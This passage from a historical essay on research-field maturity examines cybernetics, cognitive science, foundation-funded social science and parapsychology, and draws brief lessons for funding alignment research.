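Around 1970 the Mansfield Amendment restricted military research money to projects with a direct military use, and the laboratory had no such projects. Müller's later essay, *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, gives more weight to a change inside the Air Force, whose research office closed the section that had supported von Foerster. The two officials who knew the work best lost their positions. The university paid only a fraction of the laboratory's costs, and even the secretary's salary came from research grants. Von Foerster went to Washington almost every second week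 to look for money, and by August 1972 he was paying his one remaining assistant himself. He retired, and the laboratory closed for good in the mid-1970s. Ten years later, one interviewer reported, nobody at the university remembered it.

Losing a patron explains why the laboratory closed when it did, but not why nobody else wanted to fund it. Military money had also supported much of the early research on artificial intelligence, which survived the same period. Müller notes that von Foerster's peers hadn't accepted some of his ideas, which family therapists, management consultants and German sociologists later read. Other funders may have missed something valuable, or they may have thought, as Delbrück did, that cybernetics had little substance.

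### Why cybernetics came apart

Umpleby, who studied at the laboratory and later led the society, says that cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals and mostly stayed in their home disciplines. The few university programmes they founded usually closed when the founder retired or died. Because few people learned cybernetics, other researchers reinvented its ideas. Umpleby's example is the Santa Fe Institute, whose writers on complex systems rarely mention cybernetics.

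Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) pays more attention to the word "cybernetics." According to *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Kline describes cybernetics as at once a field of study, a worldview and a fad. The British Society for Literature and Science's review of the book explains that the cybernetics moment ended as "information" became the keyword of the time. A rival label is a good explanation for why people stopped using the name, but not for why those who did use it disagreed.

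Geoffrey Bowker's *How to Be Universal* (1993) helps explain why such a loose group could look so strong. Bowker describes a "legitimacy exchange", in which researchers in one field supported unusual claims by pointing to another field, whose researchers did the same in return. An outsider could easily have mistaken this for independent agreement. The exchange explains the rise of cybernetics better than its decline.

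In *The Cybernetics Group*, Heims (1991) set out to describe what the social scientists at the conferences had contributed to their disciplines, but found that the study "simply would not cohere". The study worked only once Heims treated these scientists as an elite whose conversations and shared assumptions influenced what others studied. This suggests that the conferences mattered more for the contacts they created than for any body of results.

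Members were already arguing about basic concepts in the 1940s, when they had a generous patron and before any university programme had failed. This counts against the idea that a lack of money or departments started the disagreement. A lack of departments could still explain why it lasted, because nobody had to decide what every first-year student should learn.

### A field with departments and degrees

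Cognitive science offers a partial test of this, because it did get departments. It brought together researchers who thought of the mind as something like a computer. In the late 1970s the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began a programme in the field, committing up to $15 million, later raised to $20 million, according to the psychologist Howard Gardner in *The Mind's New Science* (1985). By 1979 the field also had a journal and a society.

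A 1978 report for the foundation said the field had a common objective, to discover "the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain carries them out. It listed six disciplines that would work on this: psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. According to Gardner, the report's reception was largely hostile, partly because people in each discipline judged it from their own point of view.

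Forty years later, Núñez, Allen, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, tested whether these disciplines had combined. They looked at four things:

- which departments the authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* belonged to
- which journals cited it and which it cited, in 2000, 2007 and 2014
- what subjects the staff of the few doctoral departments had trained in
- what North American universities required for a bachelor's degree in cognitive science

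"What Happened to Cognitive Science?" (Núñez et al., 2019) reported that psychology had largely taken over the journal *Cognitive Science*. Most staff in departments offering doctorates in cognitive science had trained in one of the older disciplines, whereas people who teach mathematics or linguistics normally have a doctorate in the subject.

Of 33 degree programmes, 7 required no course explicitly about cognitive science, and only 8 devoted more than half of the required coursework to it. No subject was in the core of more than 80% of the programmes. None required anthropology, one of the field's six founding disciplines.

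Núñez and colleagues interpreted this using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes. For Lakatos, members of a successful programme protect its "hard core" of basic claims by adjusting less important hypotheses around them. Núñez and colleagues argued that various schools within cognitive science had instead challenged the field's hard core, the idea that thinking is computation, and had partly refuted it.

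### The replies

The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published several responses. None of those described here denied that the field was varied, but they disagreed about whether this was a failure.

Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, argued that the field was never supposed to have one theory. Gentner asked two of the society's founders about this. Don Norman said he had "most definitely" not expected a single coherent view of cognition. Allan Collins had only thought that a few disciplines were working on related issues and that a journal would be useful. Both men were recalling events from forty years earlier, and Gentner had sent them the critical article along with the question. Still, their answers are consistent with the Sloan report, which described a shared objective but not a shared theory.

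Gentner did agree that psychology had become too dominant. Its share of authors in sample issues of the journal rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. A separate analysis of submissions, by Cooper, found that psychology's share fell from 78.0% to 70.7% between the early 2000s and the late 2010s. But the share from AI and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%, which is a bad sign for a field that began with the idea of the mind as a computer. (Authors could list more than one field.)

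Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, criticized the citation analysis for sorting journals into a tree, which puts each journal on one branch even though an interdisciplinary journal should connect to several. Schunn also pointed out that, in the study's results, the main cognitive science journals had moved closer to each other over time and further from traditional psychology journals. That is a good reason to doubt that psychology has simply absorbed the field, but it doesn't affect the findings about degrees.

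Schunn also thought the standard was too high, because psychology might not meet it either. Psychologists have studied forgetting since the nineteenth century and still disagree about whether memories mainly decay or interfere with each other. But this could mean either that the standard is unreasonable or that parts of psychology aren't very mature.

Gentner is right that a mature field can do without a single theory. The electricians who disagreed about whether electricity was one fluid or two still built on the same results. Núñez and colleagues demanded too much by looking for a unified framework. But their evidence on degrees is a problem, because it suggests that cognitive scientists don't agree on what a newcomer needs to know. Schunn conceded that the field's schools of thought hadn't yet agreed on most of the core issues, and suggested calling the field the cognitive *sciences*.

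Departments therefore don't seem to guarantee agreement, though the evidence is limited because few universities ever created a cognitive science department (Lombrozo, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for Cognitive Science in Higher Education*). *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field* (Goldrick, 2025) describes a typical programme without a department. It had the equivalent of half a faculty post of its own, and only 2 of its 14 required courses were specifically for its students.

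### When dispersal counts as success

A movement can influence mature fields without becoming one. Gentner says that cognitive science made psychology far more interesting, since psychologists can now propose theories of internal mental structures and build detailed computer models of them. Umpleby traces four traditions back to the original cyberneticians:

| Founders | Where their cybernetics went |
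|---|---|
| Alan Turing and von Neumann | Computer science, AI and robotics |
| Wiener | Electrical engineering, especially automatic control |
| McCulloch | Second-order cybernetics |
| Bateson and Mead | Social science and family therapy |

The first two became large, successful fields, but the Macy conferences did little to create them. Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, and engineers had been analysing feedback for decades. Whitaker thinks the group had most of its main ideas by 1942 and that the conferences mostly spread them to others, especially social scientists.

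Splitting up may even have helped. Umpleby says that at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, people who wanted to understand the brain parted ways with people who wanted to write intelligent programs. The first group valued explanations of how thinking happens, while the second valued work that led to useful machines. After the split, neither group had to convince the other that its results counted.

Alignment could disperse in a similar way. RLHF is already part of ordinary machine learning. Security researchers might take over the study of how to use untrusted AI safely, and judge it by whether attackers can get past the safeguards. Interpretability might become part of a general science of neural networks, and mathematicians and philosophers might keep agent foundations. Alignment institutes and fellowships might then shrink or close while much of the work did well, so their decline would be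 poor evidence that the field had failed.

But cyberneticians could leave their broadest question unanswered without much harm, because nobody needed a universal theory of control to build a thermostat or a computer. Donors to alignment research want to know how to make very capable AI systems do what people intend, and each of the new specialties could succeed by its own standards without finding out. For example, security researchers might show that nobody can get past today's safeguards, while no one studies how a more capable model would behave without them.

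Donors could guard against this by checking which questions the established fields have neglected and continuing to fund work on them. In cybernetics, one such question was how observers affect what they study. The Macy group discussed it explicitly at only one of its ten conferences, where Wiener pointed out that measurement can interfere with what scientists observe. In the United States, the people who went on to study the question were mainly members of a society of about a hundred.

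## Foundation money and the social sciences, 1922 to 1957

The American social sciences come closer than cybernetics or cognitive science to showing what happens when patrons pay for nearly everything a field could want. Cybernetics had few jobs to offer, and cognitive science had few departments. Between 1922 and 1957, Rockefeller and Ford money paid for social science research centres, buildings, fellowships, a national council and even a new name. If lasting institutions bring researchers to agree, social scientists should have come to agree.

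In 1922 a Rockefeller official also described what agreement would look like, writing that social welfare work needed "a body of substantiated and widely accepted generalizations" about human behaviour. In 1964 a former Ford official published a book that tried to list such generalizations.

### A Rockefeller charity turns to research

The Rockefeller official was Beardsley Ruml, a psychologist in his twenties who had just become director of the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial. John D. Rockefeller had set up the Memorial in 1918 in memory of his wife, and gave it about $74 million. Its early grants went to Baptist churches, the Salvation Army and similar charities.

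Rockefeller's other foundations had been wary of social science. In 1914, after striking workers were killed at a Rockefeller mine in Ludlow, Colorado, the Rockefeller Foundation hurriedly commissioned a study of industrial relations, which brought it public suspicion and political attacks. Craver adds in *Patronage and the Directions of Research in Economics* that Rockefeller's chief adviser saw no need for research in economics because its principles were already "well known".

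Ruml persuaded the trustees to try again. He complained that academic social scientists relied on second-hand observations and anecdotes, which were of little use to anyone trying to solve a social problem. The economist Lawrence Frank surveyed the field for the Memorial in 1923 and found that graduate students learned little about research methods and that few wrote empirical dissertations.

The Memorial committed about $40 million before it closed. Bulmer, in *Some observations on the history of large philanthropic foundations*, estimates that about $25 million of this went to basic social science. Figures from the Rockefeller Archive Center show that the money was concentrated, with six institutions receiving almost $13 million between them. The University of Chicago got the most, $3.4 million, followed by the Brookings Institution with $2.8 million and the Social Science Research Council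 with $2.7 million. Columbia, the London School of Economics and Harvard each received between $1.2 million and $1.4 million.

After Ludlow, the trustees wanted to keep their distance from the research. Universities had to formally request grants, and then chose their own research problems and staff. Ruml also refused to fund groups whose main purpose was to promote particular laws. But he travelled widely, met leading academics and encouraged them to plan large programmes. According to Kohler's *A Policy for the Advancement of Science*, universities organized new research committees and institutes to receive such grants, so in this case the money came before the institutions.

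Among the new centres, Chicago concentrated on cities, North Carolina on race relations, and Harvard on industrial psychology. The political scientist Charles Merriam and others had founded the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) in 1923 to coordinate research across disciplines. Each of its committees took up a problem rather than a discipline, and the council helped the Memorial find promising people.

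The Memorial also awarded about 40 fellowships a year, nearly half of them to Europeans. Frank hoped the fellowships would free a future generation of teachers from the abstract habits of the present one, but the fellows were more varied than that aim suggests. They included Ragnar Frisch, who later shared the first Nobel memorial prize in economics for mathematical work, and Ludwig Mises, who thought economists shouldn't imitate the natural sciences.

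Ruml's preference for willing recipients led the Memorial to miss a chance to support important work in economics. An adviser reported in 1924 that the economists at Cambridge were "not at all anxious to grow" and that John Maynard Keynes had little interest in the social side of the subject. The Memorial gave them nothing for economics and instead transformed the London School of Economics, whose founders wanted to build the subject on collected facts. In 1936, Keynes published *The General Theory*, probably the most influential economics book of the century.

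The strongest results came from the National Bureau of Economic Research in New York, where Wesley Mitchell's group measured business cycles and national income. Economists could check and use these figures whether or not they agreed with him about why economies boom and crash. The Rockefeller Archive Center says the bureau owed its early success and survival largely to the Memorial's support. The Center describes "parent education", another of the Memorial's interests, as a short-lived fad.

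In 1929 the Memorial became part of the Rockefeller Foundation, partly because some trustees disliked Ruml's independence and free spending. His successor, Edmund Day, was sceptical of interdisciplinary work. As the Depression deepened, Day made economic stability a priority, and the foundation's Paris office helped set up institutes across Europe to study the business cycle. Economists in 1931 already knew that depressions mattered, so the foundation may not have imposed this research, even though it closely followed the change in the foundation's priorities.

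### The argument over social control

The sociologist Donald Fisher argued in the 1980s that Rockefeller philanthropy helped a ruling class stay dominant, partly by influencing what social scientists studied. Martin Bulmer, who had published a detailed history of the Memorial with Joan Bulmer in 1981, disagreed in a 1984 reply. *Bulmer and the Historical Sensibility* calls this the "Fisher-Bulmer" debate and explains that Bulmer thought the Memorial's aims were mainly scientific.

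The rules that let universities choose their own problems support Bulmer's view, as do the awards to both Mises and enthusiasts for statistics. But the rules are weak evidence of motive. Seim's *Rockefeller Philanthropy and the Development of the Social Sciences, 1913-1933* treats the Rockefeller boards' methods of choosing grants partly as protection against accusations of self-interest.

Fisher's side can reply that a patron influences research by deciding what counts as neutral. *Social Science for What?* makes this argument about foundations after the Second World War, which treated the main beliefs of American liberalism as beyond reasonable dispute. A researcher who wanted to know why wages were low could get a grant more easily than one who had already concluded that workers should own the mines. This argument seems right, but it would also apply to many patrons who weren't trying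 to protect their class.

Who wins this argument may matter less for the question of maturity. Both sides accept that the money pushed social scientists towards empirical research and statistics. Turner, in *Does Funding Produce Its Effects?* (1999), is more sceptical about how far foundations can change a discipline. If Fisher is right, social scientists may have seemed to agree about capitalism because people who questioned it had trouble getting funded. On Bulmer's account, social scientists had better methods but could still disagree about what to use them for.

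### Yale tries for a single theory

The Rockefeller Foundation ran its largest experiment of this kind at Yale. In 1929 it gave the university $4.5 million over ten years for an Institute of Human Relations, which was supposed to bring together psychology, law, medicine and the social sciences. *A “Not Particularly Felicitous” Phrase* (Pooley, 2016) describes the institute's first five years as a failure. The money went separately to each department, and the senior professors showed little interest in working together.

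In 1935 the university put the money under one director, and the psychologist Clark Hull became the institute's intellectual leader. Hull believed that a few mathematical laws of learning, tested by experiment, could eventually explain all human behaviour. The group met in weekly seminars, wrote books together, and added psychoanalysis and later anthropology to Hull's theory. By the late 1940s they had a combined theory but couldn't agree on a name for it, and one member proposed "lesocupethy", from learning, society, culture and personality theory.

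For more than a decade, a well-funded institute at Yale produced something like agreement, but it didn't last. Rockefeller money ran out in 1949, Hull died in 1952, and later experiments contradicted most of his laws. Yale's researchers shared problems and methods, but researchers elsewhere didn't keep building on their main results.

The institute was still good for careers. At least five psychologists who had worked there became presidents of the American Psychological Association. One of them, Donald Marquis, later helped plan the Ford Foundation's social science programme.

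### Ford gives the field a new name

Henry Ford's death in 1947 left the Ford Foundation with 90% of the Ford Motor Company's stock. By 1951 the foundation had more money than the Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation combined. The committee that planned its future, led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither, soon agreed to concentrate on social science but disliked the term.

Conservatives in Congress tended to confuse social science with socialism. Marquis also wanted to break with older work, which he described as a mixture of common sense, speculation, history, religion and "some science". After trying phrases like "social (human) relations", the planners settled on "behavioral sciences", a term Marquis had probably picked up at Yale. They hoped it would also appeal to biologists and psychiatrists.

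The Ford Foundation's planners never settled what "behavioural sciences" meant. In 1951 they reminded themselves to get a definition from Marquis, but Pooley found no sign that Marquis wrote one. Sometimes the term covered all scientific work on society, and sometimes only psychology, sociology and anthropology. The narrower version mostly reflected how the foundation divided its work, since other programmes already covered economics and political science.

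Pooley and Solovey (2010) show in *Marginal to the Revolution* that most economists ignored the behavioural sciences movement, although their liking for mathematics and statistics should have made them the easiest recruits. Economists had Ford money from another programme and many assumptions of their own, such as that people choose rationally.

The name itself spread very quickly. Pooley counted the articles and reviews in JSTOR, a database of academic journals, that used "behavioral science" or "behavioral sciences":

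| Years | Articles and reviews |
|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | under 15 |
| 1950–1954 | almost 125 |
| 1955–1959 | 1,130 |
| 1960–1964 | over 2,000 |
| 1965–1969 | over 4,500 |

Pooley also read the items up to 1955 to see whether they came from four scholars who had used the term before Ford. No more than three items in any year did, so Ford is by far the most likely cause. The counts aren't adjusted for growth in the number of articles, but that growth can't explain a rise this large.

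The number of papers that match AI safety keywords has also risen steeply. The Ford case shows that terms can spread this fast before anyone has defined them.

Some social scientists adopted the name reluctantly. The Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport said in 1955 that he wasn't entirely happy with it, but that foundations seemed to like it and he wouldn't object, because Cinderella might miss "her chance to ride in a golden coach". This is another example of Fosdick's zeal, although people can change their labels more easily than their interests. Pooley (2023) found that sponsors largely decided the topics of communication research at one bureau, while an underlying theme stayed fairly stable.

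*Carnegie, Ford, and the Rapid Rise of Behavioral Approaches* (Hauptmann, 2018) explains how the Carnegie Corporation promoted the same movement more quietly. Its officers helped put supporters of behavioral science in charge of the SSRC, then presented their own projects as the council's. One was *The Proper Study of Mankind* (1948), a popular book by Stuart Chase about the achievements of social science. Charles Dollard, a Carnegie officer, directed how Chase wrote and edited it. Readers would have taken the book for the scientific council's own view of its field, without knowing that a patron was behind it. Dollard later said that he and his colleagues had been "propagandists".

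### Grants that nobody had asked for

In the summer of 1950, Ford sent 13 universities between $100,000 and $300,000 each to study and develop their work in the behavioral sciences. None refused, but some spent the money on routine expenses. In its own evaluation, Ford guessed that at least a quarter of the $3 million scheme, which also included the SSRC, had been spent in ways it hadn't intended. Berkeley left its $300,000 untouched for eight years. In 1953 Ford paid five of the universities for fuller reports, and Michigan's committee wrote that the meaning of "behavioral sciences" was "neither precise nor stable".

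Bernard Berelson, a specialist in public opinion who ran the Behavioral Sciences Program from 1951, judged these self-studies a failure. He later said that they "got a lot of people sore", because Ford was telling universities how to reform themselves and sending outsiders to check on them.

Another scheme taught mathematics to social scientists. *The Constitution of Behavioralism* (Hauptmann, 2009) reports that a committee hoped mathematics could become "an Esperanto for the Babel's Tower of social scientists". The first summer course, in 1953, required only one semester of college mathematics.

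The programme's largest project was the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which opened near Stanford in 1954. Ford spent $10.35 million to create and endow it. Scholars from different disciplines came for up to a year, free from teaching. Berelson had wanted the Center to lead new developments in the field, and was disappointed when it became "a kind of retreat".

Estimates of the programme's total spending range from about $24 million to almost $42 million, presumably because they count different grants. Ford's trustees closed the programme in 1957. Pooley mainly blames the politics of the time. Conservatives in Congress were investigating foundations, some grants had caused controversy, and Gaither, who had protected the programme from critics inside the foundation, had stepped down as president. The new name hadn't prevented the accusations of socialism, and Berelson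 thought it had made things worse because it was unfamiliar and people associated it with a powerful foundation.

Some of Ford's leaders had doubted the science from the start. Its first president, Paul Hoffman, called it a good field in which to "waste millions and get nothing". But Hoffman left in 1953, and the closure seems to have been a judgement about political risk, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

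### How political science changed

The programme may have had its clearest effect on political science, a discipline that the people running it didn't think highly of. *Behavioralism* meant studying how people vote and form opinions, usually with surveys and statistics, instead of studying the history of laws and governments. Hauptmann found that behavioralism went from almost unknown to one of the discipline's main approaches in less than twenty years.

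Some of this happened through hiring. In the late 1950s Stanford's provost, Frederick Terman, wanted behavioralists who could bring in grants from Ford and other funders. But the political science department wanted a mix of approaches, and it hired a behavioralist, Heinz Eulau, and a traditional theorist, Mulford Sibley. The university later denied tenure to Sibley and another traditional theorist, John Bunzel, and hired two more well-known behavioralists. The historian Rebecca Lowen, whose account Hauptmann follows, thinks the department would have stayed more varied if its own members had made the decisions.

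As in the example of the 100 researchers, traditional theorists at Stanford became rarer without anyone having to persuade them.

Hiring had also sustained the older consensus. Marquis recalled that the University of Michigan's political scientists were about to fire a young colleague, Samuel Eldersveld, because they respected only historical and theoretical work. Marquis used some of his Ford grant to save Eldersveld's job, and Eldersveld later chaired the department. If Marquis remembered this correctly, Ford's money made one department less uniform, at least at first.

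### An inventory of findings

Ruml had wanted generalizations that most social scientists accepted, and Berelson tried to find out whether any existed. He commissioned leading researchers, including the sociologists Robert Merton and Paul Lazarsfeld and the political scientist Herbert Simon, to write inventories of what their areas had established. Berelson recalled that "none of them came off" and that he ended up doing an inventory for the whole field.

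The result was *Human Behavior: An Inventory of Scientific Findings* (1964), which Berelson wrote with Gary Steiner. They presented it as an account of what the behavioral sciences "now know". In *Scientific American*, the anthropologist Jules Henry suggested calling it "The Nature of Intellectual Failure in the Behavioral Sciences".

One hostile review doesn't show that the findings were wrong or trivial, and Henry may have disliked the whole approach. The missing inventories are more interesting, because several of the field's most productive researchers all failed to list its results. Busy people fail to finish commissioned work for many reasons, but so many failures together are a bad sign. And because Berelson and Steiner chose the findings themselves, the book isn't evidence that anyone else would have chosen the same ones.

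By 1972, Marquis had lost confidence in a purely scientific approach to social problems. He admitted that he had been "young, eager, overconfident" about it, and said he would now include policy and history.

### Kuhn among the social scientists

Thomas Kuhn spent 1958–59 at the Center, a year after Ford closed the programme that had created it. Most of the other fellows were social scientists. In the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he recalled his surprise at how often and how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate.

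Both history and his own acquaintances made him doubt that physicists had better answers to such questions. But he was puzzled that physicists and chemists could usually work without arguing about them. His explanation was that they shared paradigms. Once he had that idea, he wrote, a draft of the book came quickly.

Foundations had supported the social sciences for more than thirty years when Kuhn visited the Center, the best-endowed institution in the field, and noticed mainly a lack of agreement on fundamentals. But he was only one observer, and the Center was unusual. It deliberately mixed disciplines, so he probably heard more arguments about fundamentals there than he would have in a sociology department. Physicists, biologists and chemists might also have argued more if they had spent a year together discussing what science was for.

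Kuhn's year at the Center also complicates Berelson's complaint about it, because Kuhn needed a retreat. It gave him time to work on ideas he had been developing for more than a decade. His work there led to a famous explanation of why the behavioral sciences weren't unified, though Ford had funded the Center to unify them.

### What outlasted the patrons

Defenders of the foundations can fairly object that agreement is the wrong standard of maturity. Societies change, people disagree about which social problems matter, and a sociologist and a historian may both be right about the same strike. The political scientists who resisted behavioralism thought it paid too much attention to individual attitudes and too little to institutions, which differ from place to place. The field might have been less mature if it had agreed to ignore institutions.

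Survey research best supports this defence. Researchers who disagree about why people vote can still agree on how to draw a random sample and can reanalyse each other's data. Foundations trained people in these methods and paid for some of the early studies, including Michigan's survey of the 1952 presidential election. But they didn't invent the methods, which owed a lot to wartime research, advertising and the polling industry. The foundations mainly helped spread useful tools, as with Weaver's ultracentrifuges.

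This defence does not show that the programmes met Ruml's own aim. He asked for generalizations that people would widely accept, and there is little sign that the social sciences produced many. The programmes would look like a success if he had asked only for better data and better-trained researchers.

Many of the institutions survived. An *exit test* checks whether a marker of maturity lasts after the patron who paid for it stops paying, and most of the larger ones pass:

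| Institution | Main early patron | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Yale's Institute of Human Relations | Rockefeller Foundation | Declined as its grant ran out |
| London School of Economics | The Memorial | Still a leading university |
| National Bureau of Economic Research | The Memorial | Still a major centre for economics |
| Social Science Research Council | The Memorial | Continued with money from Carnegie, Ford and others |
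| Center for Advanced Study | Ford | Still open |
| Berkeley's Survey Research Center | Ford | Outlived Ford's programme |

These institutions survived their patrons' withdrawal for different reasons. The London School of Economics had students to teach, and the National Bureau produced figures that other people wanted. The SSRC found new patrons, so it hardly had to manage without patronage. The Center had an endowment from Ford, so Ford's money continued to support it after the foundation withdrew. Only some of the institutions needed anyone outside the foundations to find their research useful, and none needed agreement among social scientists to survive.

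The behavioral sciences movement, which Ford named, fared worse than its buildings. The term was still spreading in the 1960s, long after the programme closed, and anyone judging the field by the use of its name in 1969 would have thought it was at its peak. Pooley thinks the movement had already begun to break up by then. New funding favoured work within single disciplines, and revelations about secret military and CIA sponsorship damaged the movement's reputation.

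Berelson's inventories failed, but a modified version would test a field's maturity better than survival does. Instead of dividing the field into areas, a patron could ask a dozen researchers from rival schools to list separately the findings they would expect a newcomer to build on. The patron could then publish the lists side by side, including any empty ones. For alignment, this would cost less than a single fellowship programme.

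## Parapsychology: journals, a society and official affiliation without acceptance

*Parapsychology* is the study of *psi*, a term for telepathy, knowing the future (precognition), moving objects by thought and similar abilities. Its researchers have had a university laboratory, journals, a professional society, an endowed chair and official affiliation with America's largest general scientific organization. Most other scientists still doubt that psi exists, and critics would expect the field's list of findings to be empty. This makes parapsychology a good test of whether formal recognition implies acceptance.

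### From guessing cards to a profession

J. B. Rhine ran the Parapsychology Laboratory at Duke University from the 1930s. In a typical experiment, someone guessed the order of a shuffled pack of 25 cards, which had five copies of each of five symbols. Chance alone gives five correct guesses on average, so Rhine looked for people who consistently scored higher. He called the supposed ability extrasensory perception, or ESP.

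Several well-known mathematicians took an interest in the statistics, and in 1938 the journal *Science* published a paper on the exact odds. Both sides could check the odds, whatever they thought of telepathy.

Rhine's group started the *Journal of Parapsychology* in 1937. In 1957 he proposed a professional society at a workshop in his laboratory, and the Parapsychological Association began that June. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Parapsychological Association (PA)*, full members must have written a paper of high professional quality, and most qualify with a doctorate or an academic post. The association takes no position on whether psi is real.

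The money came mainly from private donors. The Parapsychology Foundation sponsored conferences and offered prizes, and the novelist Arthur Koestler left money for a chair at the University of Edinburgh. One critic estimated in 1979 that about 200 active researchers were spending around $4 million a year, though he thought the true figure could be between $1 million and $20 million.

By the 1980s, about 50 American colleges and universities offered for-credit courses in parapsychology, and Cambridge and several other universities had awarded doctorates for research in it. The psychologist James Alcock, one of the field's main critics, agreed that it was organized much like any other discipline (Alcock, in *Parapsychology*, 1987).

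### Four applications

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, had about 300 affiliated societies in the 1960s. The chemist Douglas Dean organized most of the parapsychologists' applications to join them. His account appears in *The PA-AAAS Issue* of *Mindfield*, the Parapsychological Association's bulletin.

A society had to be at least five years old to apply. It needed approval from a committee, then the board of directors, then the council, which had about 530 members. The Parapsychological Association first applied in 1963 and failed. In 1967 the committee recommended it, adding that it wanted to encourage research and wasn't saying that ESP was proven. Some of the directors thought the idea preposterous, and the board refused to put it to the council. The council objected and called for a vote the following year, but in 1968 a new committee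 rejected the application before the council could vote.

For the fourth attempt, in 1969, Dean sent each of the committee's twelve scientists about four and a half pounds of material answering questions on six procedural matters and seven criteria. He showed that two-thirds of the society's members had doctorates, that nine were fellows of the AAAS, and that universities had accepted about 50 theses in the field. This time the committee and the board both approved.

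The council met in Boston on 30 December. Its chairman, Bentley Glass, said the committee thought the society was studying "controversial or non-existent phenomena", but that it used scientific methods and was open to critics. One member objected that the phenomena didn't exist, so parapsychology was a "null science". Another said the council didn't know enough to vote.

Margaret Mead, the anthropologist from the Macy conferences, then spoke in favour. She said that parapsychologists used statistics, double blinds and other standard methods, and that scientists had often studied things the establishment didn't believe in. Dean, watching from the gallery, estimated that 160 to 180 people raised their hands in favour and 30 to 35 against.

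The committee and the board had approved the application before Mead spoke, though later accounts tend to give her most of the credit. Her speech may have changed some votes. Dean estimated that fewer than half of the council's members voted. Those who voted yes were agreeing that parapsychologists worked scientifically, which someone could believe while expecting them to find nothing.

### Wheeler's attempt to reverse the vote

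In January 1979 the physicist John Wheeler came to an AAAS meeting in Houston to talk about quantum mechanics and found himself on a panel with parapsychologists. He had opposed the affiliation when he was on the AAAS board in 1969, and he now asked the AAAS to end it in an appendix to his paper. The New York Review of Books printed the appendix, "Drive the Pseudos Out of the Workshop of Science", that May.

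Wheeler suggested requiring parapsychologists to supply "one or two or three battle-tested findings" to be members. This would have made affiliation depend on results as well as methods. He also complained that the AAAS's name made the field's fundraising look legitimate. Dean had expected this effect in 1969 and welcomed it.

Wheeler weakened his case during the discussion by accusing Rhine of falsifying an experiment about fifty years earlier. The witness he relied on denied it, and *Science* published Wheeler's retraction. In January 1980 the AAAS council adopted rules that require two-thirds of the relevant section committee's members, and then two-thirds of the council, to vote for removing an affiliate. The society had been admitted on a show of hands but was now quite hard to remove, so its continued affiliation shows little about what scientists think of it.

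Sources disagree about whether the affiliation lasted. An article on the Parapsychological Association's own website (Berger (2025), in *Historical Figures of the Parapsychological Association*) dates it from 1969 to 1979. The end date is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps prompted by Wheeler's campaign that year. The physicist Sean Carroll found the association on the AAAS's list of affiliates in 2008 and objected to its inclusion in a blog post (Carroll, in *American Association for the Advancement of PseudoScience*). Annalisa Ventola, the Parapsychological Association's executive director, represented it at AAAS business meetings in 2014 and 2016. The association describes itself as an affiliate since 1969 and gives no end date.

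### What the elite scientists thought

The sociologist James McClenon surveyed members of the AAAS council and some of its section committees in 1981. Of the 339 who replied, fewer than 4% thought science had established that ESP exists. Another 25% thought it likely, and 50% called it impossible or a remote possibility. Yet 69% said investigating ESP was a legitimate scientific undertaking.

These answers fit the 1969 vote, since most of these scientists approved of the research without believing in what it was looking for. The survey is old, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Still, these scientists belonged to the organization that had recognized the field twelve years earlier, and Alcock says they were the most sceptical group surveyed in twenty years.

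Psychologists, who know the experimental methods best, were unusually sceptical. A 1979 survey of professors at 120 American colleges and universities found that 73% of those in the humanities, arts and education thought ESP was established or likely, compared with 55% of natural scientists and 34% of psychologists.

Affiliation brought the field fewer benefits than Dean had hoped. He had predicted that membership would rise once scientists could join without risking their jobs, but the society had about 300 members in both the 1980s and 2002. Affiliation did allow the society to present symposia at several AAAS meetings in the 1970s, the first to about 250 people, but Mindfield lists only two at national meetings after 1979.

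Textbook coverage is harder to interpret, because a textbook can mention a field in order to criticize it. Psi Encyclopedia's *Parapsychology in Psychology Textbooks* reports that the subject was missing from 37% of psychology textbooks in a sample from the 1980s, 46% in the 1990s and 42% in 2002, so more than half mentioned it. One well-known textbook had an extensive overview while the psychologist Daryl Bem was a co-author, and later editions dropped terms like "ESP" from the index.

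### Bem's experiments and the replications

In 2011 Bem published nine experiments on precognition in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading mainstream journal. This was stronger outside recognition than affiliation, because referees had judged particular results.

In the first experiment, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the correct side at random only after they had guessed, so they should have been right half the time. When the picture was erotic, they were right in 828 of 1,560 trials, or 53.1%. That is 48 more than expected by chance, and luck alone would produce a result at least that good about once in a hundred attempts. Bem found no such effect with other pictures.

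The psychologists Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, tried to repeat a different one of the nine experiments, in which practising words after a memory test had seemed to improve people's scores on it. They registered their plans in advance, ran the experiment three times with 150 people in total, and found no effect.

Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016) replied with a larger body of evidence in *Feeling the future*, where they combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries and concluded that the effect was real. Combining experiments doesn't remove their faults, and if researchers are more likely to publish successes, adding more published studies won't correct for that. The result may therefore be weaker independent confirmation than it appears.

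The Transparent Psi Project tried to settle the matter for Bem's first experiment. Fifteen researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and fourteen who didn't agreed on a design and decided beforehand what each possible result would mean. The software sent every guess directly to a public database, so nobody could quietly drop bad results, and outside auditors monitored the study (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023, *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*). At least 2,100 people took part in several laboratories, and they guessed correctly 49.89% of the time.

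The same method has since failed on a larger scale. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, tested 26,483 people online in three studies. The table gives the results for erotic pictures.

| Study | Trials | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bem (2011) | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| Transparent Psi Project | 37,836 | 49.89% |
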